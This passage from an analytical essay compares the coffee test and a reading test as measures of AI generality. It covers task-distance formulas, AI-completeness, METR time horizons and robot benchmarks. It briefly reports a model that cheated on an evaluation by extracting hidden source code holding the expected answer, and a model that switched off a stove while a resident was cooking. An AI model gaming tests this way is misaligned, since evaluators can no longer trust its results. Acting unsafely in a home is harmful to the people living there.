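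Reading tasks vary in the same way, since a stored answer key is enough to pass one known exam. Making coffee in any kitchen therefore takes more than passing that exam, and answering questions about any children's book takes more than following a script to make coffee in one kitchen. We can't tell whether making coffee or learning to read is more general until we specify which kitchens and which books are included.

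With enough homes, the shortest program may be one that learns. Hernández-Orallo points out that a system with unlimited trials can use a very short policy, which is to try every possible program and keep the best. This policy is equally short for every task. But running every program would damage a huge number of kitchens, so a realistic measure has to limit the trials.

Letting the system remember earlier trials also removes a problem with measuring generality by policy length. Outputting a long text without a pattern is a narrow task, but it seemed to need a long policy. If the system sees the right text after its first attempt, the short policy "copy what you saw last time" is enough. But the measurement then depends on how many trials the tester allows.

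### Tossing a coin between coffee and reading

Hernández-Orallo combines two tasks by tossing a coin, possibly a biased one, before each trial to decide which task the system gets. The tolerance has to be low for the combined task to require ability at both. With a fair coin and a tolerance of 0.5, a system that reads perfectly but never makes coffee is acceptable.

Suppose that at zero tolerance learning to read has a difficulty of 30, making coffee has a difficulty of 40, and the mixture has a difficulty of 55. (Real figures would be far larger.) If the tasks had nothing in common, the mixture would come to about 70, so they share about 15, which might be for understanding speech or knowing what people want. Hernández-Orallo defines the distance between two tasks as

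$$d(\mu_1,\mu_2) = 2\hbar\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_1 \oplus \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_2\right) - \hbar(\mu_1) - \hbar(\mu_2)$$

where $\oplus$ stands for the coin toss. Here the distance is $110 - 30 - 40 = 40$. It is the sum of two amounts: the 25 that a reading machine would need in order to make coffee as well, and the 15 that a coffee robot would need in order to read.

The coffee robot has less left to learn because making coffee is more difficult than learning to read, which doesn't show that making coffee is more general. The difference between what the two robots have left to learn (25 − 15) is the same as the difference between the difficulties of the two tasks (40 − 30). It would still be 10 if the mixture had a difficulty of 45 or 65.

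Measuring a task's breadth requires other tasks. Hernández-Orallo suggests mixing the task with each member of some class of tasks and seeing how often the difficulty stays nearly the same. If a coffee robot could learn to wash up, lay a table and read a recipe with almost no extra work, making coffee would cover all three. He asks whether some task might even help with every other task, as psychologists think general intelligence does. The result would depend on the class of tasks chosen, and nobody has calculated it for either test.

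### Ranking by conversion

Computer scientists often use reductions to rank problems without measuring them. A reduction uses a solver for one problem, plus a limited amount of extra work, to solve another. The best-known example concerns NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be converted into it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP.

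Using this to compare making coffee and learning to read would normally require a formal statement of each task. Several researchers have tried to avoid that requirement by including a person in the model of computation. Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, proposed a human-assisted Turing machine, a computer that can put questions to a human and use the answers. Nobody has to write down why the girl in the ice cream story cried, because the human knows. The online notes *ai complete* represent the work a procedure takes in this model as a pair $\langle \Phi_H, \Phi_M \rangle$, for the human's work and the machine's. Some procedures can't be ranked against each other until someone decides how to weigh human time against machine time. For example, one might take ten minutes of human work and an hour of computing, while another takes twenty minutes of each.

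Two other proposals copy the vocabulary of NP-completeness more closely. Demasi, Szwarcfiter and Cruz (2010), in *A Theoretical Framework to Formalize AGI-Hard Problems*, call a problem AGI-bound if solving it takes human-level intelligence, and AGI-hard if it is at least as hard as every AGI-bound problem. Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, imagines a function called the human oracle, which takes in one string of symbols, returns another, and can do anything any human mind can do. An AI problem is one that the oracle can solve. It is AI-complete if every other AI problem can be converted into it in polynomial time. A problem is AI-hard, whether or not the oracle can solve it, if a solver for it would also solve an AI-complete problem. Yampolskiy's example of an AI-hard problem is programming, because it includes assignments such as "Write a program to pass Turing Test", which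 no human was known to be able to do.

Yampolskiy claims to prove that the Turing test is AI-complete. The argument is that any problem the oracle can solve can be put to the machine as a question during the test, and the machine should give the oracle's answer. But a machine passes the Turing test by being indistinguishable from a person. If a judge asks it to prove a difficult theorem, it can say it was never any good at maths, as most people would. The conversion works only if the judge insists on the best answer any human could give, which is a much harder test than Turing's. Yampolskiy also describes an oracle that gives the average human answer. The claim is more plausible for that oracle, but it then covers fewer problems.

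His rule of thumb for finding other AI-complete problems is to ask whether every possible Turing test question could be put in the form of the problem. Chess fails because a board holds too little information. Each of its 64 squares is either empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so a board can encode at most about 237 bits, even counting illegal positions. That is roughly 30 characters of plain text, which is too short for many questions.

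### From coffee to reading and back

Suppose we have a machine that passes the reading test and want to use it to make coffee. It can probably tell us that coffee needs hot water, and it can interpret a manual and work out what a householder means by "not too strong". But it can't move, grip a cup or feel how heavy a kettle is. It has learned to interpret still pictures, but it hasn't learned to watch coffee as it pours and stop in time.

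If we provide a robot body, the result depends on what the body can already do. If it can describe the kitchen in words and carry out instructions such as "fill the cup", we could present the situation as a story about a robot in a kitchen and ask the reading machine what the robot should do next. This might well work. But if the body accepts only motor commands, the machine would have to work out how much current to send to the left elbow in the next hundredth of a second, which the grade-school curriculum doesn't teach.

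In the other direction, the coffee robot has a camera, can hold a conversation, and may be able to read the word "decaf" on a jar. But it hasn't needed to follow a plot, tell fiction from information, or judge whether a book was fair to its villain. We could give it a text reader that reads each book aloud. Yampolskiy uses such a reader to reduce written question answering to speech understanding. The robot would then hear every word correctly, but it might still not understand the story.

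This reduction can be made to work, though in an odd way, by using the householder's order to pose a reading question. The robot has to make coffee to the householder's taste, and the test doesn't restrict how the householder expresses it. A householder could read the robot a story and say, "I'll have two sugars if the girl was right to be upset, and none if she wasn't." A robot that could satisfy every possible householder would therefore be able to answer any yes-or-no question about any book. Real householders don't order coffee like this, so a robot that succeeded in 95 per cent of ordinary homes might still fail every order of this kind.

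| Free help | Using a reading machine to make coffee | Using a coffee robot to read |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lacks movement, touch and live vision | Lacks most reading, plot and criticism |
| Body that takes motor commands | Still lacks control of the body | No change |
| Body that can already pour and grip | May work | No change |
| Program that reads text aloud | No change | Still lacks plot and criticism |

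We therefore have to decide how much help the converter may give. Yampolskiy limits the extra work to polynomial time, but that doesn't restrict what the converter can contain. If a program can make coffee within that limit, we could put the whole program in the converter and never use the reading machine. Computer scientists have the same difficulty with yes-or-no problems that can be solved in polynomial time, because any two of them can be converted into each other, except those whose answer is always the same. Reductions are informative about NP because most experts think NP-complete problems can't be solved that quickly.

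If making coffee and learning to read were both AI-complete, each could be converted into the other, and they would rank equally under the theory. This is quite likely under the definitions given. Yampolskiy quotes a 1992 encyclopedia of AI that described both vision and language understanding as AI-complete. To get a ranking, we would have to limit the converter's length as well as its running time. The converter would then have to contain whatever the solver lacks, which is close to measuring the extra difficulty of a mixture.

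### What would success prove?

J. Storrs Hall, who proposed the coffee test, thought, for economic reasons, that only a general system would pass it. On the Foresight Institute's page about the workshop, he wrote that one could write most of the skills by hand, but that building a coffeemaker into the robot would be much cheaper. He concluded that the only economical way to approach the test would be to build a robot that can learn, and that such a robot could also learn any similar household chore. Adams and colleagues repeat this conclusion and add that cheating would be extremely difficult. They allow that the robot might have a database of every coffeemaker ever manufactured, but think that programming the movements for each one in every kitchen layout would cost too much.

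The argument works well against a list of scripts, for the same reason that the general program was shorter beyond 450 kitchens, but less well against a laboratory that wants to pass the test for its own sake. Researchers do spend more on a demonstration than the result is worth to a customer, as IBM did with Deep Blue, which could only play chess. A robot with a built-in coffeemaker would still not qualify, since the test requires it to use what is in the house.

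Hall's argument also leaves out systems that learn a single task, which fall between those with hand-written skills and those that can learn in general. A company could train a robot on recordings of people making coffee in ten thousand homes. The robot might then make coffee in nearly any kitchen but be useless at laying a table. McPherson (2021), in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, gives the example of AlphaGo, which learned to play Go better than any human but had been shown to do well only at board games. This gap seems to me the more serious one, because such systems are now usually built by training them on examples.

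A system can also pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Psychologists have tested whether dolphins, sea lions and many other animals can choose which of two panels has fewer dots. Hernández-Orallo wrote a program for a version of this task in which the dots vary in size. The program picks 100 random points on each panel, checks how many land on black, and chooses the lighter panel. It chooses correctly about 87 per cent of the time without counting any dots, and the pass mark in many studies is 80 per cent. Raising the pass mark to 95 per cent would exclude this program, though perhaps not a better one of the same kind.

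McPherson concludes that completing a single task, such as making coffee, can't show general intelligence, and warns that people may later "downgrade" tasks they now think require it. Machine translation is a good example. Demasi and colleagues named it among the difficult problems on the way to AGI, and Yampolskiy listed it as a candidate for AI-completeness. By 2021, McPherson counted it among the tasks AI could do at expert level or better, while saying in the same article that no AI could adapt to new tasks as people do. The theory can fairly be defended on the grounds that AI-completeness is about every possible text, including those that nobody can translate without knowing some obscure fact about the world. But practical tests use a sample of cases and allow some mistakes, so passing one doesn't show that a system has solved the AI-complete version.

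Adding more tests doesn't entirely solve this, because a developer could write a narrow program for each task and a simple one that chooses between them. Adams and colleagues worried about this approach, which they call the "big switch statement", after the programming instruction that selects one of several pieces of code. For our two tests, the simple program would run the coffee program if there is a front door and the reading program if there is a book.

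Adams and colleagues didn't rule out that human intelligence works like this, but they didn't want to encourage the approach. They noted that many of the abilities on their list involve learning, so the programs behind the switch would have to be able to learn a good deal. They also recommended a few dozen closely related tasks in surroundings not fixed in advance, such as any preschool instead of a particular one. A switch then takes more work to build, for the same reason that scripts took more work when there were more kitchens. A switch is still possible, and one between two good learners might deserve to count as fairly general.

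More recent systems give Hall's economic argument some support. Yampolskiy wrote that no program could write software from a plain description except in very restricted domains. Large language models now do this routinely, and the same models translate, answer questions about scientific papers and attempt the mazes and Sokoban boards described earlier. Their developers found it worthwhile to train one large model on a great variety of material instead of writing a separate program for each task, much as Hall expected for household chores. However, this happened first with text and pictures, which are plentiful and cheap to copy. A robot's experience of gripping and pouring is much more expensive to collect, so a narrow coffee robot could still be cheaper to build than a general one.

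Many of these systems also contain a kind of switch, since the model can use a calculator or a search engine. This matters less when the model can work out which tool to use for a request nobody anticipated. We could test whether a machine that passed both of our tests can do this by giving it an unfamiliar coffeemaker and the printed manual, and asking for a cup of coffee. A machine that only switched between a reading program and a coffee program would have trouble, because neither program can both read the manual and pour the coffee.

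## Can human performance serve as a common yardstick?

People learn both to make coffee and to read, although nobody has written down the physics of pouring or everything a reader must already know to understand a story. We could therefore compare the two tasks by how much time, practice or growing up people need before they can do them. We wouldn't need to model the kitchen, because we would time people in a real one. Hours are also a common unit for both tasks, and they don't depend on the choice of camera or programming language.

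### Time, practice and age

Suppose a visitor to an unfamiliar house takes ten minutes to make coffee. A person reading 200 words a minute would need 500 hours to read the six million words in the earlier example, not counting the assessments.

Adams and colleagues guessed that a ten-year-old could manage the coffee test with a week's practice, or seven hours, assuming an hour a day. Most American states require about 180 school days a year, so six years of school include 1,620 hours of reading lessons, assuming 90 minutes a day. If we compare ages instead of learning time, the figures are ten for coffee, from the same guess, and about twelve for reading, when American children finish sixth grade.

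| Human measure | Coffee | Reading | Reading divided by coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to perform | 10 minutes | 500 hours | 3,000 |
| Time to learn | 7 hours | 1,620 hours | about 230 |
| Age at success | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |

Reading ranks above making coffee on all three measures, but the margin ranges from a fifth to a factor of 3,000. The ages also depend partly on adults' decisions, since parents keep small children away from boiling water and schools choose when to teach each skill. English children start school at four or five and Finnish children at seven, so a difference in the age at which they learn to read needn't reflect a difference in the task.

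Counting only the week's practice leaves out even more. At 14 waking hours a day, a ten-year-old has been awake for about 51,000 hours. She has spent some of them learning to carry a full cup and talk to strangers, and she can usually read the word "decaf" on a jar. If we count those years as practice for making coffee, the seven hours hardly matter. But she also needed many of those years to learn to read, since that's when she learned to talk and found out that ice cream melts. There is no obvious way to divide the years between the two tasks.

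Anyone who compares people with machines has this problem. OECD's *Tasks and tests for assessing artificial intelligence and robotics* points out that every adult brings decades of experience to a task, and that researchers usually know very little about that experience. One of its suggestions is to give a machine a month of practice on sample tasks before testing it. That would roughly match the child's week, but not the child's previous ten years of experience.

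For some tasks, we can even predict human time without timing anyone. Fitts's law gives the time $T$ that a person takes to move a hand to a target of width $W$ at a distance $D$:

$$T = a + b \log_2 \frac{2D}{W}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants that researchers measure. Doubling the distance to the kettle's switch adds only $b$, which is usually a fraction of a second. The OECD chapter describes models that combine laws like this one, and says they are remarkably accurate for some tasks but not for those that require higher-order reasoning. They might accurately predict the time taken by the practised movements in making coffee, but they wouldn't predict how long a child needs to decide whether a book was fair.

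### METR's time horizon

The best-known use of human time in AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person takes. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

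For most of its tasks, METR pays people to do the work as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. These people are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. Each model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results. The chance of success at a task that takes people a time $t$ is

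$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

where $h$ is the model's horizon and $\beta$ shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a typical $\beta$ of 0.6, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. For an 80 per cent chance of success, the task has to be shorter than $h$ by a factor of $2^{(\ln 4)/0.6}$, or about 5. That agrees with METR's original results, in which 80 per cent horizons were roughly a fifth as long.

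METR gives the example of an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to the curve, this agent has a 91 per cent chance of completing a ten-minute task. That estimate doesn't apply to making coffee, even though it takes ten minutes, because GPT-5 has no arms and the curve covers only tasks like those METR used. Those tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. METR warns that horizons on other work may differ by several orders of magnitude, and that models do worse on messier tasks. It also compares its timings to those of a new hire, since an experienced employee who knew the project would be faster.

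Horizons doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). In May 2026, METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A month later, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on how one treated the model's attempts to cheat. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

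METR has since tried to extend the scale by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In their update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues say that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing far shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark suggests.

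### Applying the horizon to coffee and reading

METR's definition of a task shrinks one of the ratios in the table. If someone solves a thousand one-hour maths problems, METR counts that as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could have shared the work. Six hundred people could share the school's books in the same way, so 500 hours of reading isn't one long task. A 1,000-word picture book with ten minutes of questions takes 15 minutes, which is 1.5 times as long as making coffee, not 3,000 times. The time it takes to learn to read can't be divided this way, because the person learning has to take all the lessons.

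A ratio of 1.5 is too small to rely on. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's figures to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If people vary that much at making coffee and reading picture books, timing a slow person at the first and a quick person at the second could easily reverse the order of the two tasks.

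Minutes of human time also don't convert evenly into difficulty for machines. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the machines hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model's horizon can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The cup of coffee and the picture book both fall within that 2-to-30-minute range. If the curve had the same shape outside software, their times of 10 and 15 minutes would be almost no help in judging which is harder for a machine.

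The pattern may well be different outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to existing benchmarks in other fields. As of early 2025, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in science questions, maths contests and programming. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer through its screen, so a model that could do a 100-minute programming task might manage only a screen task of one to two and a half minutes. Inaccurate mouse clicks may be part of the reason, since they were involved in more than three quarters of one sample of 550 failures at such tasks.

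Driving is the closest of these fields to a robot in a kitchen. METR counted an hour of Tesla's self-driving without the driver taking over as success at an hour-long task. If takeovers happen at random, once every $k$ minutes on average, the chance of lasting $t$ minutes is $e^{-t/k}$, which falls to a half at

$$t = k \ln 2 \approx 0.69k$$

Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months, compared with 2 to 6 months in software and reasoning. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo didn't publish the data needed to check. The same formula would work for a coffee robot. If the robot needed rescuing once every 30 minutes on average, its horizon would be about 21 minutes, and it would make a ten-minute cup of coffee without help about 72 per cent of the time.

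For robotics, METR used RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and treated the length of the demonstrations as the human time. But a motion-planning program generates those demonstrations, so their length doesn't measure how long a person takes.

For some tasks, length also hardly matters. On one set of questions about videos, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7 per cent correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4 per cent for those of half an hour to an hour. METR considered this link too weak to support a horizon, and suspects that a longer video doesn't add steps to the question. Making coffee has a similar problem. If the machine drips for four of the ten minutes, those minutes count towards the human time but require only waiting.

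### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

We can also compare tasks by which human abilities they demand and how much of each, instead of by how long they take people. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) does this for questions put to language models. It uses 18 scales, which cover abilities such as attention, comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding other people, as well as several kinds of knowledge. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and has a written guide that describes each level up to 5 and beyond. A language model reads the guide and a question, then assigns the question a level.

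Zhou and colleagues rated about 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks in this way. They then measured how often each of 15 language models succeeded at each level, which gives a profile of the model's abilities. Using a new question's ratings and a model's past results, they could predict fairly well whether the model would answer correctly, even when the question came from an unfamiliar benchmark.

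The scales include reasoning about physical space, but not gripping, pouring or balance. Suppose we rated reading at 3 for comprehension and 3 for understanding people, and making coffee at 2 for each. Reading would look at least as demanding in every way. If we added a scale for handling objects and rated making coffee at 4 and reading at 1, the two tasks would become incomparable. (These ratings are invented.)

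Somebody could write the missing scales. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, already rates jobs on abilities such as finger dexterity and arm-hand steadiness. But combining lists from different fields is hard. The OECD chapter warns that "reasoning" means different things in different lists, and that a loose match between lists can hide important differences. The predictions would also need testing again, because good predictions about written questions don't show that ratings for handling objects would predict failures such as spilling coffee.

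### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed the difference to evolution, which had shaped sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years but abstract reasoning for very little time. People find seeing and moving easy because they inherit most of what these tasks require.

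If Moravec was right, measures based on human performance underrate making coffee. A person pours a cup in five seconds, but that time doesn't include the evolution of the hand. A person is in effect a reference machine with a large built-in library for gripping and balancing. Reading also benefits from evolution, since it relies on sight and speech, but writing is only about five thousand years old.

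A recent test of robot control appears to fit the paradox. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times, kept only its notes and code, and then faced ten new scenes of each. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving the packages. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts and did very well at playing a toy piano. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models put a total of five dishes in the rack. When a model did get a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed it between its palms instead of gripping it with its fingers.

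A person puts a dish in a rack in a few seconds, while recent models can do programming tasks that take skilled people hours. The relationship between how long a task takes a person and how hard it is for a machine therefore seems very different in the two kinds of work. Some of the difference may come from the robot, though, which had only three fingers on each hand.

People may have arrived at the paradox by picking striking examples. Chess was hard for people and fell to machines early, while folding laundry is easy for people and has been hard for robots. But telling day from night in a photograph is easy for both, and predicting next year's share prices is hard for both, and neither case seems paradoxical. Without a neutrally chosen list of tasks, we can't tell whether the tasks people find easy tend to be hard for machines, or whether the two kinds of difficulty are only loosely related.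 A loose relation would still count against using human performance as a yardstick, but it wouldn't show that human measures consistently underrate physical tasks.

Robots are also improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) follows the best robot-control systems on five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent in a year, and then to 43 per cent in the next three months. General language models now rank first and second, ahead of systems designed to control robots. Playground argues that robot skill is improving faster than coding skill. The index is the company's own, three months is a short time, and Playground says that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Still, if evolution's head start were the main obstacle, it would be surprising for models trained largely on text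 to overtake specialised systems.

Part of the obstacle may be ordinary engineering. Laurente-Ticong also describes an experiment by a group called Robocurve, in which a version of Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. With better control software, the same model succeeded in all 10 and took 4 minutes, while the human time for the task stayed the same.

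### When are two everyday tasks the same?

So far we have assumed that we know what a person is doing when we time them. The psychologist Michael Cole and his colleagues found this much harder to establish outside a laboratory than they had expected. In the autumn of 1976 they began studying 17 children aged eight to ten at a small private school in Manhattan. They recorded the children in class, in formal tests and in an after-school club whose activities included cooking. The researchers wanted to find the same mental tasks, such as remembering and classifying, in all three settings.

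In *Locating tasks in psychology and education*, Griffin, Cole and Newman (1982) found plenty of cognitive tasks in the tests and some in the classroom, but almost none in the club. They report that the club's cakes got baked without anyone doing anything that a cognitive psychologist could recognise as thinking. In a test, the psychologist sets the goal and stops the child from changing it, whereas children in the club pursued several goals at once and could alter a problem or make it go away. They concluded that cognitive tasks are "constructed, not discovered".

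Cole and Traupmann write in *Comparative Cognitive Research* that social scientists have no accepted rules for judging whether two mental tasks are similar, unless the person judging built the tasks. Without such rules, social scientists can't say how often somebody has practised a task in daily life, or whether skills used in two different places are the same.

Their main example is Archie, a child in a cooking club who had a severe learning disability. He read almost two years below his third-grade level and had to sound out the word "cat" every time he saw it. The researchers who ran the club had watched him work through recipes with a partner, which involved reading, measuring and coordinating with other people, and thought he was one of the more competent members. They learned of his disability only when his teacher asked whether he had been a problem.

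The abilities needed for cooking and reading can be hard to separate, even though many adults who can't read make good coffee and some people who read well can't use their hands. Archie, for example, had recipes to read when he cooked. His partner may have read out the hard words, or he may have guessed them from the ingredients on the table. It is unclear whether he did the same reading task in the club as in class, with help, or a different task. Cole and Traupmann found that both his difficulties and his abilities showed up in every setting, so his disability didn't simply disappear when he cooked.

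This matters when we try to list the abilities that our two tests share. The coffee robot may have to read a label on a jar, and we have to decide whether that is a small part of the reading test or only recognising a familiar shape. Griffin and colleagues compare the problem to measuring two pieces of wire, one hair-thin and the other coiled. Even with a perfectly accurate tape measure, we have to decide how far to stretch or uncoil the wire, and that depends on what we want it for. Likewise, when we time a person with a stopwatch, we have to decide whether the coffee task includes chatting with the householder, and whether it ends when the cup is full or when somebody drinks from it.

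METR avoids most of this by building its own tasks, with fixed instructions and a program to check the result. The reading test is partly similar, because a school writes its assessments. The coffee test fixes a few rules, such as no physical help, but the kitchen's owner determines the rest. Using one model of coffee machine and one order would make the times easier to compare, but it would also remove much of the variety that made the test seem general.

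As a compromise, Griffin and colleagues put the same topic or problem into lessons, group work and clubs, and used it as a tracer to follow what changed between settings. For our tests, the tracer could be the manual for an unfamiliar coffee machine. A child could answer written questions about the manual in class, then use it to make coffee at home. This would show how well the child handles the same problem in both settings, but not how much of either test that problem makes up.

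### What human time measures

The time a person takes to do a task is a poor measure of its generality. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers by hand requires 400 single-digit products, which take 20 minutes at three seconds each, before any adding. That is twice as long as making coffee, though the multiplication is a much narrower task. The time a person takes to learn a task is a slightly better measure, since most children learn the rule for long multiplication long before they finish learning to read. But learning to juggle seven balls can take years, and the skill has few other uses.

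Human time therefore measures the effort a task takes for a person with human hands and a human childhood. That can be what we want to know. If a robot takes over making the coffee, someone in the house saves ten minutes, however hard the robot was to build. An employer deciding what to automate would also care about the time saved. But human measures are weak evidence of generality at best. Reading takes far more lessons than making coffee, which may mean that it draws on a wider range of abilities, or that evolution prepared us less for it.

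## Can machines' results put the two tasks on one scale?

Examiners can rank questions by difficulty without analysing what each one demands. They estimate the difficulties from which students got which questions right. We could try the same with machines by giving many of them both tests, and we wouldn't need a model of the kitchen or a stopwatch. But so far, robots have attempted only parts of the coffee test, and most machines that read well have never controlled a robot.

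### How far robots have got with coffee

No robot seems to have passed the full coffee test. *The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026) cites a median expert forecast of 2034 for a version in which a robot must make coffee in three unfamiliar homes without a mistake.

Robots have made coffee in kitchens, though. Jacobs's *The age of household robots might finally be here* describes Memo, a wheeled robot from Sunday Robotics, making an espresso in Mountain View, California. It fills the filter holder with ground coffee, presses it down, locks the holder into the machine, puts a cup in place, starts the machine and delivers the cup. This is most of the brewing and serving, but one demonstration doesn't give a success rate or show that Memo could use another kitchen. Companies also put a lot of practice into such skills. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to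 do your job* (2026) describes a man who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee by remote control to train humanoid robots.

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the evidence on household robots. It found good evidence that robots could fold laundry and tidy up in homes they had never seen, but almost none for the other household tasks it assessed. Cooking had the widest gap between the demonstrations and the full task. The paper advises against assuming that a skill transfers to new places unless somebody has shown that it does.

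Since then, a team from Stanford and Caltech has tested a humanoid robot in an unfamiliar kitchen, as Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* reports. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra explored the room through the robot's cameras, built a simulated copy to remember where things were, and then chose the robot's actions. The robot gathered bags of coffee on the kitchen island, threw away spoiled milk, and found somebody's tablets in a drawer. The team had shown only two jobs, in one laboratory kitchen, and neither involved brewing.

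A robot without hands can also converse and make coffee. *Faulty Coffees* (2026) describes Basil, a talking robot that served coffee in a housing complex. Basil asked residents what they wanted, remembered regulars' orders and started a coffee machine by Bluetooth, but residents had to put their own mugs in the machine.

The clearest counts come from simulation. *RoboCasa365* (2026) provides simulated kitchens and tasks, one of which is to place a mug under a coffee machine and start the machine. The best model in the paper's tests succeeded at most 30 per cent of the time, and it often failed because it put the mug in the wrong place. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports 11 successes in 50 attempts with a different model. According to *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026), RoboCasa's maintainers tested another system and counted 5 successes in 30 attempts at placing the mug.

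General language models have had mixed results in the same simulator. In *Robo-Harness K1* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash controlled the robot without any training in these kitchens. It succeeded in 2 of 30 attempts at three coffee tasks, and never placed the mug or pressed the button. The agent in the *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) tried 50 tasks five times each, in kitchens it had not seen. It failed all five attempts on only four tasks. Preparing coffee was not one of them, so the agent must have done it at least once.

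| System | Setting | Parts of the coffee test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo | Kitchen in Mountain View | Brewing, serving | Demonstration |
| Basil | Housing complex | Conversation, brewing | Residents placed their own mugs |
| Stanford and Caltech's robot | Unfamiliar laboratory kitchen | Searching | Two other jobs shown |
| ZimaBlue | Simulated kitchens | Placing the mug, starting the machine | 11 of 50 |
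| Robo-Harness K1 | Simulated kitchens | Separate steps of brewing | 2 of 30 |
| Auriga | Unfamiliar simulated kitchens | Placing the mug, starting the machine | At least 1 of 5 |

None of these trials starts at a stranger's front door. Results in one home may also be a poor guide to results in others. *HomeLoop* (2026) tested Gemma, an open Google model, on household tasks in simulated homes. Gemma passed 42 per cent of 174 home-and-task combinations in ten additional homes, compared with the 60 per cent expected from its results on the same tasks in the main house. In seven of eight additional homes, it also switched off the stove while a resident was cooking.

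Robots have had higher success rates at other jobs. Apple trained a system called HALO in 1,000 virtual homes, and Spider's Web's *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026) reports that a robot using it succeeded 91 per cent of the time in real interiors it had not seen. This result is evidence about making coffee only to the extent that the robot's job resembled it, and walking to the right room is a very different skill from working a coffee machine.

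Even with good hands, a machine could fail to make coffee by misjudging what to do. *Can Claude teach me to make coffee* describes an informal trial in which Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave the instructions and a person carried them out. Claude made three mistakes that needed human help, in a job that might take an experienced person seven minutes. If mistakes occur at random at that rate, the chance of making none is $e^{-3}$, or about 5 per cent. One attempt with a 2025 model is weak evidence about current models, but the method is a good way to separate knowing what to do from being able to do it.

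### How far machines have got with reading

Nobody seems to have put a machine through a school's whole reading curriculum either, probably because developers no longer find school-level comprehension a useful challenge. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 710 out of 800 on the reading and writing part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. It got only 2 out of 5 on an advanced school exam in English literature, which requires essays.

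Newer models can do well on much harder material, such as Lau and colleagues' graduate-level science questions, even when the questions are shown as pictures of text. A sixth-grade story requires far less specialised knowledge, but the reader has to follow characters over many pages, which short science questions don't test. Pictures of text also don't test whether a model can follow a story told partly through illustrations. A picture book might show a child hiding a broken cup while the text mentions only that she was very quiet.

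Critical reading is even harder to score. Two careful teachers may disagree about whether a book was fair to its villain, so a machine's mark would depend partly on who marked its answers. A machine could also repeat what reviewers had written about a well-known book. A test of its own judgement would need new books and several markers who didn't know which answers came from the machine.

A current model would probably pass much of the comprehension part of the reading test, while a current robot would probably fail the coffee test. This suggests that making coffee is harder for current machines. But the evidence comes from different machines, scored in different ways, so we can't use it to measure how much harder.

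### Item response theory

Psychologists have a standard method for putting people and questions on one scale, called item response theory. In a common version, the chance that test-taker $i$ succeeds at item $j$ is

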